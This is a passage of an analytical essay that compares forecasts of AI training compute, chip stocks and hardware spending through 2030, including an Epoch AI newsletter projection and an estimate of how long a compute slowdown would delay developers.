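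If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest training run would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations at the end of 2030. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5x a year, it would by then equal about 2 billion H100s. Completing the run in 100 days would take about a quarter of that stock at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, or half at 20%. If spending on AI hardware and buildings grew 1.7x a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. The forecast is physically possible only if one company, or several together, can concentrate far more of the world's chips on a single model than anyone does now.

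In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI expected either a slowdown or a much larger role for AI in the economy. It assumed that world capacity would grow about 3x in 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would grow faster than that for a few years by taking a larger share of it. Once they had most of the world's capacity, their growth would depend on chip production. Epoch AI did not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and chips would continue to improve.

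The second forecast has the stronger argument about hardware, since the first depends on the largest run's share continuing to double. But the second forecast's timing is much less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic might run short of chips to take over in three years or in more than five, and a fall in demand could slow spending before then.

A slowdown in the growth of training compute may set developers back by only a year or two by 2030. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year until the end of 2027 and 2.5x a year afterwards. By the end of 2030, the largest training run would be an eighth of the size it would have reached without the slowdown. If methods still improved 3x a year, developers would reach the effective compute they would otherwise have had at the end of 2030 about a year late. If slower hardware growth also cut the improvement in methods to 2x a year, the delay would be about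 two years.
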